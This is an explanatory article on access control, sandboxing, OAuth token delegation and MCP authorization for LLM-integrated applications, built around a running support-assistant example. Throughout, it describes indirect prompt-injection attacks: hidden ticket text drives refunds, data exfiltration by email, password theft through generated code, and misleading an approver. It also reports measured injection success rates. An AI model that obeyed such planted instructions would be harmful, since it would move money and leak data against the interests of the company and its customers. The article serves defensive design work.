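# Role-based access control and sandboxing for LLM-integrated applications

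## What an LLM-integrated application can do, and with whose permissions

An LLM-integrated application is software in which the output of a large language model (LLM) triggers actions, such as querying a database, calling another company's service or running a program. Examples include a support assistant that looks up and refunds orders and a coding agent that edits files and runs tests, but not a chatbot that only writes replies. These applications often act with the permissions of the person using them, and sometimes with wider ones, so a bad output can cause an unwanted payment or leak a file.

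Engineers limit the damage in two main ways. Role-based access control (RBAC) gives users permissions only through roles, such as "support agent" or "manager", and a service rejects any operation that the user's roles do not cover. Sandboxing runs code in an environment that restricts which files, network addresses, processes and secrets the code can reach. Both ideas are older than language models, but LLM-integrated applications add a component that turns ordinary text into commands, and some of that text comes from strangers.

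Developers have been giving models tools rapidly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. A growing share of these tools take actions.

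### From a request to an action

Consider a company whose staff use a support assistant. Ana is a support agent. Ben is a manager, and he may do everything Ana may do and also issue refunds. The assistant has five tools:

| Tool | What the code behind it does | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` | Finds and returns customers' messages | Ana and Ben |
| `query_db` | Reads the customer and order database | Ana and Ben |
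| `issue_refund` | Sends money back to a customer | Ben only |
| `send_email` | Sends a message from the company's address | Ana and Ben |
| `run_python` | Runs a program that the model has written | Ana and Ben |

Everything in this list is ordinary. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes refunds for lost orders among its examples of a tool.

Suppose Ana asks what the customer in ticket 4812 is unhappy about, and whether the company charged them twice. The application sends the model her question and a definition of each tool, which gives its name, description, and arguments. The model returns a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, here `search_tickets` and the number 4812. The call does not itself access or change any ticket or database. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code in the application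 reads the call, runs the search, and sends the model a new request with the conversation so far and the search result. The model may then return a second call, to `query_db`, and the process repeats until the model returns an answer for Ana instead of another call.

The model's provider can also run tools itself. Anthropic does this for web search and code execution, among others, and one request from the application can trigger several searches before a response comes back. A company can inspect each call before its own code runs a tool, but when the provider runs the tool, the company is mostly limited to deciding beforehand whether to enable it and reading afterwards what ran.

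A defender can intervene between the model's request for a tool call and its execution. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that allows or refuses each call at this stage. The application's code can also make some decisions instead of the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that the application already knows. For example, if the user has picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no arguments, and the code should supply the order number. OpenAI recommends this to make calls more reliable, but it also improves security because text in a ticket cannot alter an argument that the model never supplies.

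### Why the model's judgement is not enough

Now suppose that whoever wrote ticket 4812 included instructions, invisible on Ana's screen, for the assistant to refund a large sum and email order records to an outside address. When `search_tickets` returns the ticket, these instructions enter the model's input alongside Ana's question. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection, and it is often hidden in data the model reads. It is "indirect" when it arrives through a document, an email or a web page that someone else wrote. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public competition in indirect injection, attribute the exposure to the growing use of agents that process outside emails, documents and code repositories in high-stakes settings.

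A language model can't reliably tell instructions from data because it receives both in the same form. The developer's instructions, Ana's question and the customer's ticket reach it as one run of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and it only predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by keeping the command and the data apart, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Training, and markers around untrusted text, can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it very possible that nothing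 will ever prevent it completely.

A second difficulty is that users often want an agent to act on instructions it finds in data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarise an issue on the code-hosting site GitLab, finds that it depends on another issue, and summarises both. The user didn't explicitly ask for the second summary, but including it makes the answer better. A support ticket is an extreme case, because its purpose is to ask for something. "Please refund my order, it never arrived" is an instruction from an outsider, and an assistant that ignored it would be useless. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, whether such an instruction counts as an attack depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about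 its origin.

Current models have low measured failure rates against prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 models. The Sol version failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat. When the attack was in content that an agent was processing, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Anthropic has reported better numbers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on a browser agent running Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

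Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, it would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers can also try again. At a 3% success rate, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is about 95%. That figure overstates the danger because real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists a trick once will probably resist it again. However, a support desk accepts tickets from anyone, and a determined attacker can keep varying the text.

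Christodorescu and colleagues draw a comparison with an older protection, a processor setting that marks a region of memory as data so that nothing in it can run as a program. Nobody would rely on that setting if it worked only 99% of the time, because attackers would look for the other 1%. A model that has learned to refuse bad calls offers only probabilistic protection. It is worth having, but another safeguard has to hold when it fails. David C suggests estimating the risk by assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the tools. For ticket 4812, a stranger would then be able to use five tools, one of which pays out money.

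### Principals, permissions and two old rules

Since the model's output cannot settle whether a call is acceptable, something else must. Much of the vocabulary for such decisions comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A principal is the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and which can therefore be held accountable. In an LLM-integrated application, it is the person, program or organisation whose authority an action uses. A permission is the right to perform one operation on one kind of object, such as reading tickets. Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when Ana logs in with a password. Authorization determines whether that principal may do what it requested.

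People confuse the last two, which causes serious problems with AI agents. The payment service may authenticate the support assistant correctly without establishing whether Ana, Ben or a customer's ticket prompted the request. Surapani and colleagues argue that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action on a person's behalf. They treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

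Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege, every program and user should operate with only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues studied 11 real attacks on AI agents and found violations of least privilege in several, including the theft of data through Microsoft's Copilot and a leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin.

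The rule is harder to apply to an assistant than to an ordinary program. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance, but an assistant's task changes with each request. Summarising ticket 4812 requires only `search_tickets`, while Ana's next question may require `query_db`. A role covers everything Ana might do in her job, so it nearly always grants more permissions than her current task requires.

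Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If Ben moves to another department at noon, an assistant that relies on the morning's check will keep issuing refunds in his name all afternoon. They also noted that the rule requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This requirement is hard to meet in LLM-integrated applications, because a call to `issue_refund` contains only a tool name and some arguments, which don't show whether Ben's question or a stranger's ticket led to it.

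A third rule from the same tutorial is to refuse access by default and allow it only when there is a reason to. An enforcement point that follows this rule keeps a list of the tools Ana may use and refuses all others, including new tools that nobody has classified yet. The opposite approach, listing what is forbidden, tends to fail silently. Similarly, David C warns against filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can rephrase endlessly.

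### The confused deputy

Suppose the company takes a common shortcut and gives the assistant one account at the payment service. Ben needs to issue refunds, so the account has permission to issue them. When Ana opens ticket 4812, the model follows the hidden instructions and the application calls `issue_refund`. The payment service pays the refund because the account has permission, even though neither Ana nor the customer had any right to issue one.

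This failure predates the web. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* recounts what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, and users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in that directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

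Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and none works well. The compiler cannot refuse all files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. Refusing the billing file by name helps little, since the directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone granted the compiler its licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which authority applied to which file. A program tricked in this way into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority is called a confused deputy.

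Ambient authority makes such confusion possible. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define it in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". For example, a program on a Unix system opens a file by supplying the file's name, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the program's permissions. The assistant's access to the shared payment account is ambient in this sense.

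Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on. The refund tool without arguments loosely resembles this idea if the application's code sets the order from a choice Ben has made.

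The parallel with Hardy's compiler has a limit, however. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and does not think engineers can repair them as they can a classical deputy. Suppose the company drops the shared account and checks every call against the logged-in user's permissions. The ticket can no longer trigger the refund in Ana's session, because she may not issue one. But if Ben opens the same ticket, the call goes through because he has permission to issue refunds, even though he never asked for this one. The deputy is then using Ben's authority, rather than its own, on behalf of a stranger.

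One proposal, which David C credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, would also cover Ben. When a model processes text from another party, its privileges drop to that party's. After reading ticket 4812, the assistant could do only what the customer could do. This is probably the right approach for email from strangers, but it is a serious limitation at a support desk, where most of the job is acting on what customers write.

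### What a service accepts and what a process can reach

The access control discussed so far determines whether a service should accept an operation. A sandbox limits what a running process can reach, whatever the process tries to do. Surapani and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether an endpoint is reachable and whether a particular call to it is permitted. The support assistant shows why a company should use both controls.

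Ana is allowed to use `run_python`, so the role check correctly passes when she asks for a chart of this month's tickets. But the model has read ticket 4812, and the program it writes also opens the application's settings file, copies the database password and sends it to an outside address. The access check only determines whether Ana may run a program. It does not control what the program does once it starts. With the password, the attacker may be able to query the database directly and bypass the checks on `query_db`. A sandbox that contains no settings file and blocks connections to unknown addresses prevents this without changing Ana's permissions.

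Even if the company runs the whole assistant inside a strict sandbox, the hidden instructions can still trigger `issue_refund` in Ana's session. The sandbox keeps the process from seeing stray files and lets it contact only the few addresses on its egress allowlist, the list of network destinations open to it. That list has to include the payment service so that Ben can issue refunds. The refund request from Ana's session therefore goes from an approved process to an approved address, and the sandbox lets it through. To refuse it, the payment service or an enforcement point in front of it must be able to identify the request as coming from Ana's session and determine that Ana may not issue refunds.

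## Roles, permissions and sessions

To refuse the refund in Ana's session, an enforcement point needs a record of what Ana may do. RBAC stores this record as two lists, one pairing people with roles and one pairing roles with permissions. These are shorter than a single list that pairs each person with each permission they hold.

Computer systems have used roles since the 1970s, but the definition of a role long varied between products. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) formally modeled the idea in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) reworked that model into a draft standard for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, and the American National Standards Institute approved a standard in 2004.

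### The formal model

The model has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). A user is a human being, although Sandhu and colleagues allow the concept to include "intelligent autonomous agents". A role is a job function, such as support agent. Permissions can only grant access, so the model uses constraints to express prohibitions.

Two relations connect these sets:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, is a set of pairs of a user and a role, such as (Ana, support agent).
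- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, is a set of pairs of a permission and a role, such as (read tickets, support agent).

A user can have several roles and a role several users, and the same goes for permissions and roles.

A session is a stretch of work by one user, who switches on some or all of their roles for it. Each session s has a single user, who stays the same until it ends, and a set of active roles, roles(s). The active roles can change, but they must be roles that UA gives to that user. The session's permissions are those of all its active roles put together:

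perms(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s) }

The system finds the session a call came from and allows the call only if one of that session's active roles has the required permission.

Suppose a company has 300 users, 4 roles and 20 permissions, and each user has one role. UA has 300 pairs and PA has at most 4 × 20 = 80, so administrators maintain at most 380 assignments. Granting permissions directly could take up to 300 × 20 = 6,000 grants. If each role needs 8 of the 20 permissions, administrators maintain 332 assignments instead of 2,400 direct grants. Roles also simplify changes, since giving 200 support agents a new tool takes one new pair in PA instead of 200 grants.

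According to *Role-Based Access Control in Retrospect* (Franqueira and Wieringa, 2012), these savings depend on having far fewer roles than users and on each role's permissions staying fairly stable while people come and go.

### The roles of Ana and Ben

Ben may do everything Ana may do, and a role hierarchy avoids listing her permissions again under his role. The hierarchy is a partial order on the roles, written manager ≥ support agent, in which the senior role inherits every permission of the junior one. Inheritance passes along a chain of roles, and two different roles can't inherit from each other.

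| Role | User | Permissions assigned directly | Permissions inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Ana | Read tickets; read customer and order records; send company email; run a program | None |
| Manager | Ben | Issue refunds | All four of the support agent's |

PA has five pairs here, and without the hierarchy it would need nine.

Inheritance can also grant too many permissions. In an example from Franqueira and Wieringa, a project manager ranks above a programmer and so inherits permission to change live code, which the manager may not have the skill to do safely. Sandhu and colleagues would move that permission into a private role that programmers hold but the manager's role does not inherit.

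A role's name is a poor guide to what it permits. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026) describes Agent ID Administrator, a Microsoft role for managing AI agents. Its holders could also make themselves owners of other programs' accounts and then use those accounts' permissions. Microsoft fixed this in April 2026. Ferraiolo and colleagues require a system to be able to list each role's users, but they make listing a role's permissions optional because many accepted products could not do it. A company that connects a model to its tools should insist on a list of each role's permissions as well.

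### Sessions when one assistant serves everyone

The application must open a separate session for each of the 300 people the support assistant serves, even if the assistant is a single program, because a session has only one user from start to finish. It must also check every tool call against the session that produced it. The payment service must also be able to identify the session's user, which is a separate problem.

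Some arrangements don't fit the model well. If Ana and Ben both write to the assistant in a shared chat channel, the channel can't be a session. The application could check each request against the person who made it, but anything the assistant fetched for Ben would stay in the conversation for Ana to read. Giving the channel only the permissions that all its members share is safer but more restrictive. A nightly job that sorts tickets runs without a human user, so it needs a user identity and a narrow role of its own.

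Sessions can also help when Ben opens ticket 4812, which contains hidden instructions for a refund that he has the right to issue. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, a user can work in a junior role and switch on the powerful one only when it is needed. If Ben reads tickets as a support agent, a call to `issue_refund` fails in his session too. He can switch on the manager role once he has decided to pay a refund, ideally in a new session where the model has not read the ticket.

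This protection fails if the model can switch on the role itself. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skilder, a system that lets the model do this. The model starts with a short catalogue of roles, "learns" one to unlock its tools, and may learn another when the conversation moves on, for example from support to fraud. The model cannot add roles to the catalogue, which is fixed when the session starts.

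Stettler and colleagues tested this with a user who first asked for ordinary support and then pressed the assistant to delete accounts, claiming a manager's approval. When the catalogue was limited to first-line support, six models refused or escalated in all 60 runs and deleted nothing. When the models had every tool available and no hard limit on their role, they responded safely in only 58.3% of runs. The researchers work for Skilder's vendor and tested a simulation of Skilder's authorization layer, so the result supports the design more than the product. Ben's catalogue must therefore omit the manager role while he is reading tickets. Otherwise, the hidden instructions could tell the model to activate that role and then issue the refund.

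### Is a tool one permission or several?

The simplest way to apply RBAC to an assistant is to treat each tool as a permission. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) does this with a matrix that has a row for each role, a column for each tool, and a 1 wherever the role may call the tool. Its design also needs a check on the data that a call touches, because a store manager who may search tickets should see only those from their own store.

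*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) argues that permissions should attach to resources rather than tools. To let an agent add one event to a calendar, a user typically has to hand over the whole calendar interface, so the agent can also read and change every other event. In the paper's framework, a permission combines an action, such as read, write or create, with a set of resources, such as all events in October 2026. When the agent makes a call, code from the calendar application works out which permissions the call needs. The framework subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if none are left over. Permission to read October's events therefore covers reading those on 15 October, but not deleting them. The framework relies on the application to label its own calls correctly, so an agent with only read permission could delete an event if the application labelled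 the deletion as a read.

By this standard, the support assistant's tools vary in how well they work as permissions. `search_tickets` is close to a single permission if every support agent may read every ticket. `query_db` bundles at least one permission per table. `issue_refund` performs one operation, but on any order and for any amount. `run_python` barely works as a permission, because what a program can do depends on what the sandbox lets it reach.

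A developer can safely treat a tool as one permission if the role should cover every call the tool accepts. Otherwise, the developer should split the tool or have the enforcement point check the arguments. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives an example of argument checking. Its role for network operators inherits a read-only role, adds one permission, and limits the data centre argument to the names of three sites.

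### Roles for people, for agents, or for both

Many companies now assign roles to agents as well as people. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends treating every agent as a principal, with its own identity, explicit roles and a preconfigured set of tools. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, an agent can hold some administrator roles, but Microsoft blocks many of the most powerful ones. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes using an agent's role as a lasting upper limit on what the agent can do. An agent with the role DataReader could never call a tool that writes data, even if its plan included that step.

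If only the agent has a role, Ana and Ben have the same powers when they use it, which recreates the problem of the shared payment account. If only people have roles, an agent that the company built to summarise tickets can issue refunds whenever Ben is using it. It is better to give roles to both and allow a call only when both permit it:

allowed(s) = perms(the user's active roles) ∩ perms(the agent's roles)

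The summarising agent can then only read tickets, even for Ben. The support assistant, whose role includes all five permissions, can issue refunds for Ben but not for Ana. Surapani and colleagues similarly note that an operator may offer tools that a particular user is not allowed to use, and that a user may ask for something the operator forbids. The 2001 draft standard does not cover this case because it limits users to people for simplicity. In early 2026, NIST (2026) was still asking the public for views on how to identify and authorize AI agents.

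### The same refund under five schemes

RBAC is one of several ways to decide whether to allow a request. Suppose Ben asks the assistant at 7 p.m. to refund $80 on the order in ticket 4812. The ticket is assigned to Ana, who reports to Ben, and his manager role is active.

| Scheme | The company's rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Access control list (ACL) | The refund service keeps a list of names, and Ben is on it | Allow |
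| RBAC | Managers may issue refunds | Allow |
| Attribute-based (ABAC) | Managers may refund up to $500 between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. | Refuse, because it is too late in the day |
| Relationship-based | People may refund an order if its ticket belongs to someone who reports to them | Allow |
| Capability | Whoever presents an unforgeable reference for refunding this order may do so | Refuse, unless Ben's session has received one |

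The ACL and RBAC produce the same access decision and differ mainly in upkeep. With ACLs, when Ben leaves the company, someone has to find every list with his name on it. RBAC also makes it easier to see what a group can do. Sandhu and colleagues point out that on a Unix system, looking up a group's members is easy, but finding out what the group may do generally means searching the entire file system.

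Unlike roles, ABAC can account for the time and the amount, but it makes it harder to know what anyone can do. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) warn in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that working out one user's permissions can require running a large set of rules in exactly the order the system would. Relationship-based control suits rules about one's own team or customers, but somebody has to keep accurate records of who reports to whom. A capability works well for granting the right to make one particular refund, but the company then has to control where the capability goes.

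Companies can combine these schemes. Kuhn and colleagues favour a version in which roles set the maximum permissions and attribute rules can only take permissions away. The office-hours rule would then stop Ben at 7 p.m., but no mistake in an attribute rule could let Ana issue a refund. This suits an application whose calls come from a model, because the role table still shows the worst that can happen in each person's session.

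### Role explosion

Pure RBAC needs a separate role for each combination of attributes that affects permissions. If the company has 4 regions, 3 products and 3 staff grades that all matter, it needs 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 roles, or about one for every eight of its 300 users. Adding one yes-or-no condition, such as whether someone is on probation, doubles the number to 72. This growth is called role explosion. Franqueira and Wieringa describe an extreme form in hospitals, where each doctor may need a separate role because doctors should see only their own patients. RBAC no longer saves any work when there are as many roles as users.

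The combined scheme also reduces the number of roles. Kuhn and colleagues describe a system with ten yes-or-no attributes, which could require 2^10 = 1,024 roles. If four of the attributes rarely change and six change often, building roles from the first group and rules from the second requires at most 16 roles and 64 rules. If the support company's regions and products only determine which orders a person may handle, it needs only three roles, one for each grade, and two rules requiring the order's region and product to match the user's.

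Zisad and Hasan (2026), in *LLMAC*, tried to measure how pure RBAC copes with conditions like these. The test used seven rules for handling students' homework, one of which bars people from reviewing their own work. On synthetic requests, RBAC made the right decision 14.5% of the time and ABAC 58.5%. But the only possible answers were allow and deny, so reversing every RBAC decision would have scored 85.5%. RBAC's low score therefore probably reflects how Zisad and Hasan set up the comparison more than any property of RBAC. Their proposed replacement, a language model trained on such decisions, scored 98.5%, but ordinary code was enough for the task, since the program that labelled the test data had already applied the seven rules exactly. The experiment does illustrate a real limit of RBAC, because a person's role can't include facts about the homework, such as whether it has had two reviews.

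### One person requests and another approves

Many organisations don't let one person complete a sensitive transaction alone. This principle, separation of duty, is meant to ensure that fraud or a major error can happen only if several people collude. Ferraiolo and colleagues define two forms of it, each using a set of roles and a number n of at least 2.

- Under static separation, no user may be assigned n or more roles from the set. If the set is {refund requester, refund approver} and n is 2, nobody can have both roles.
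- Under dynamic separation, a user may have the roles but may not activate n or more of them in the same session. Someone who is both a cashier and a cashiers' supervisor has to drop the first role, and so close the cash drawer, before taking up the second.

Suppose refunds above $500 need a request from one person and approval from another. Ana can request them and Ben can approve them. Static separation conflicts with the role hierarchy, because if support agents may request refunds, Ben inherits that permission as a manager. The draft standard counts inherited roles and does not allow a static separation rule between a senior role and its junior. The company would have to put requests in a separate role that managers do not inherit. Dynamic separation is too weak because its formal definition applies to one session at a time, so Ben could request a refund in one session and approve it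 in the next.

A rule about the individual refund works better. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for controlling the documents that AI agents rely on, in which reviewers may approve other people's drafts for publication but never their own. The system enforces this rule in its programming interface, so a faulty or malicious client cannot get around it. Similarly, the payment service could record who requested each refund and reject approval from the same person. It would also have to check that the request came first, because RBAC as Sandhu and colleagues define it does not cover sequences of operations.

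Suppose the same assistant acts for both Ana and Ben. If it logs in to the payment service under its own name, the requester and the approver are the same user, and the service blocks every large refund. A developer might avoid this by giving the assistant two accounts, but then the assistant could request and approve a refund on its own. Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation of duty fails unless each user identifier corresponds to exactly one person. The payment service therefore has to record Ana and Ben as the users, even though the assistant sends both messages.

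Correct records don't make the two decisions independent. The hidden text in ticket 4812 might lead the model to draft a $900 refund request for Ana and then tell Ben that the request is routine. Both would then agree to it without colluding, because the same stranger's text misled them. To prevent this, ordinary code should show Ben the order, amount and payment history directly from the database, and he should approve the refund with a button the model can't press.

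### A role that fits the job but not the request

When Ana asks for a summary of ticket 4812, the assistant needs one permission, but her session has four. The hidden instructions tell the assistant to email order records to an outside address. The calls to `query_db` and `send_email` both pass the role check, as they should, because support agents look up orders and email people outside the company every day.

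The company could split the role so that Ana reads tickets in one role and sends email in another. But she would have to switch roles many times a day and would probably leave both on. Four permissions also have 15 possible combinations, so creating a separate role for every kind of task would lead back to role explosion. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that RBAC supports least privilege but cannot enforce it, since an administrator can always make a role too broad. A tighter limit requires choosing permissions for each task from those the role allows.

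## Whose authority the application uses

The payment service can apply Ana's permissions only if it can link a request to her session. It receives a network message with a credential attached and checks the permissions of whichever principal the credential represents. That principal may be a shared account, the logged-in user, or the assistant itself.

### Ana's refund under three arrangements

A service account is for a program instead of a person. The company's shortcut is to make all payment calls through one such account, called a shared service account. The company could instead have the application send a token, a short digital record that the service can verify, showing that the application is acting for Ana. Or it could give the assistant its own identity, separate from every user and every other program.

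Suppose the hidden instructions in ticket 4812 lead the model to call `issue_refund` in Ana's session, and nothing stops the call before it reaches the payment service.

| Arrangement | What the service sees | What it does | What its log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | "Support", an account that may issue refunds | Pays | Support refunded the order |
| Ana's authority, delegated by token | Ana, acting through the assistant | Refuses, because her role does not cover refunds | Ana's session attempted a refund through the assistant |
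| The assistant's own identity | The assistant, whose role covers refunds | Pays | The assistant refunded the order |

The shared account creates a confused deputy, because the service can't distinguish Ana's calls from Ben's. If other programs use the account too, the log doesn't show that the assistant made the call. The credential is often a static key that works for anyone who has it. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

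Giving the assistant its own identity improves the log and lets the company disable the assistant without stopping other programs. But the assistant is still a confused deputy when it acts for Ana, because its role has to include refunds so that it can also act for Ben. An agent identity is enough when there is no user, as with the nightly job that sorts tickets.

The application could keep the shared account and check Ana's role before it sends a request, but this doesn't protect the payment service if requests can reach it another way, such as from a second program with the same key. Microsoft therefore advises every downstream service to check roles and scope again on each call instead of relying on the agent's software to have done so.

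The best way to delegate Ana's authority to the support assistant is with a token that identifies both of them. NIST criticises giving an agent the user's password because the service then can't distinguish the person from the agent, and the log attributes the agent's actions to the person. The same happens when a coding agent runs under a developer's own account on a laptop.

### From Ana's login to a token for the payment service

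OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for this kind of delegation. An authorization server issues tokens, and each token has one or more scopes, which are labels for what the application may do, such as `orders:read`. In the common version, delegation works like this:

1. The assistant's code sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with the scopes it wants.
2. Ana logs in and approves the request.
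3. The server sends back a one-time code, which the assistant's code trades for an access token.
4. The assistant's code attaches the token to its requests, and the receiving service checks it every time.

The model should never handle the token. Ordinary code adds the session's token to the call, so text in a ticket can't change whose authority the call uses.

A scope limits the application without giving the user new rights. If a configuration mistake put `refunds:issue` in Ana's token, the payment service should still refuse the refund because her role doesn't allow it.

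The assistant may already hold a token from Ana's login that only its own application should accept. It can trade this for a token meant for the payment service through token exchange, which an internet standard called RFC 8693 defines. The assistant's code sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Ana, and an actor token, which represents the assistant. The server can then issue a token like this one:

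| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Whose authority the request uses |
| Actor | Support assistant | Who is using it |
| Audience | Payment service | Which service should accept the token |
| Scope | `orders:read` | What the assistant may do there |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | When the token stops working |

Including the actor in the exchange is optional, but it lets the service apply limits to both Ana and the assistant and record both in its log. Without it, the assistant impersonates Ana, and the service can't tell them apart.

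The assistant also has to prove its own identity before it can get an actor token. Surapani and colleagues recommend that the credential for this only authenticate the running program, and that permission to act be granted separately, after a check of the user, the policy and the requested call. Otherwise the assistant's startup credential alone would grant broad access.

### Stolen, stale and revoked tokens

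The audience field limits the damage if a token leaks. A malicious email connector that receives Ana's email token can't use it at the payment service, which should reject any token with another audience. But someone who steals a payment token can still use it there. NIST recommends considering Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes the sender prove that it holds a secret key tied to the token. This stops many thieves but not prompt injection, because the assistant rightfully holds the key when it makes the harmful request.

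Short token lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works and how long a person keeps old permissions after changing jobs. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Many services check a token's signature and expiry without contacting the authorization server, so they may accept a token after it has been revoked. If the assistant obtained a refund token for Ben at 11:59 and he moved to another department at noon, a 60-minute token would still work at such a service until 12:59, and a 15-minute token until 12:14. A service that looks up Ben's current role on every call would refuse the token from noon.

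The company also has to revoke any refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the application could otherwise use to keep getting new access tokens without another login.

Expiry times also match tasks poorly. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after its task is finished or expire halfway through a long one. They would revoke authority when a task ends or is cancelled, when the model or its prompt changes, and when the operator detects an injection. For a refund, the simplest policy is to discard the token as soon as the payment goes through.

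### What MCP requires

Many assistants reach services through Model Context Protocol (MCP) connectors, and the protocol has its own authorization rules based on OAuth. The current version of these rules, *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), is dated 28 July 2026. Dissanayaka (2026) says in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that this version hardened the protocol after failures involving confused deputies and tokens with the wrong audience.

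Under these rules, the application must name the connector it will call whenever it requests a token. The connector must verify that each token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other. To call a separate payment service, the payment connector needs a new token, which it could get through another token exchange. It can't forward the one it received from the assistant.

A request with a missing, invalid or expired token gets a 401 error. If the token is valid but its scopes are too narrow, the connector should return a 403 error that lists the scopes needed. An application acting for a user should then normally try "step-up authorization", in which it requests a new token with those scopes added to its previous ones.

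With step-up, if ticket 4812 leads the model to call `issue_refund`, the connector replies that the token lacks `refunds:issue`, and the application asks for that scope. The authorization server should refuse in Ana's session because of her role, but Ben may see a permission request triggered by a stranger's ticket. He might notice that something is wrong, but NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep an agent working. If he approves, the application has a token with its old scopes and the new one, and can keep using the refund scope until the token expires.

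The specification lets applications handle a 403 in other ways. For refunds, the assistant should stop and let Ben start the payment himself, using a separate token that covers only the refund.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a connector can follow the protocol and have none. Under the specification, connectors that run locally and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead of using MCP's authorization. Such a connector may have whatever keys the user has stored on the machine, with none of the audience checks. *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), by the security vendor Tigera, notes that the release candidate left agent identity, per-request authorization, delegation and audit outside the specification. A company that uses MCP has to supply these itself.

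### Effective permissions

A token that identifies both Ana and the assistant lets the service intersect their permissions, and the task adds a third limit. The effective permissions are those that the user, the application and the task all allow:

effective = U ∩ A ∩ T

For the support assistant, the sets are:

- U(Ana) = {tickets, records, email, programs}
- U(Ben) = {tickets, records, email, programs, refunds}
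- A = {tickets, records, email, programs, refunds}
- T(summarise ticket 4812) = {tickets}
- T(refund the order in ticket 4812) = {tickets, records, refunds}

| Task | Effective permissions for Ana | Effective permissions for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the ticket | {tickets} | {tickets} |
| Refund the order | {tickets, records} | {tickets, records, refunds} |

When Ben asks only for a summary, the hidden instructions can't trigger a refund, even though he has the right to issue one. They also can't retrieve order records or send email in either his session or Ana's.

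The protection depends on where T comes from. If the model chooses the task's permissions after reading the ticket, the ticket's author can influence the choice. Ordinary code should therefore set T from Ben's request, or from the button he pressed, before the model reads any outside content. If the code can't determine the task, it should refuse by default and treat T as empty.

T can also be narrower than a whole permission. Instead of the whole "refunds" permission, it can allow one refund of up to $80 for the order in ticket 4812.

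For the nightly job, the permissions of its own identity replace U. Ben set up the job, but it shouldn't use his token, because it would then have his permissions and would probably stop working when he left.

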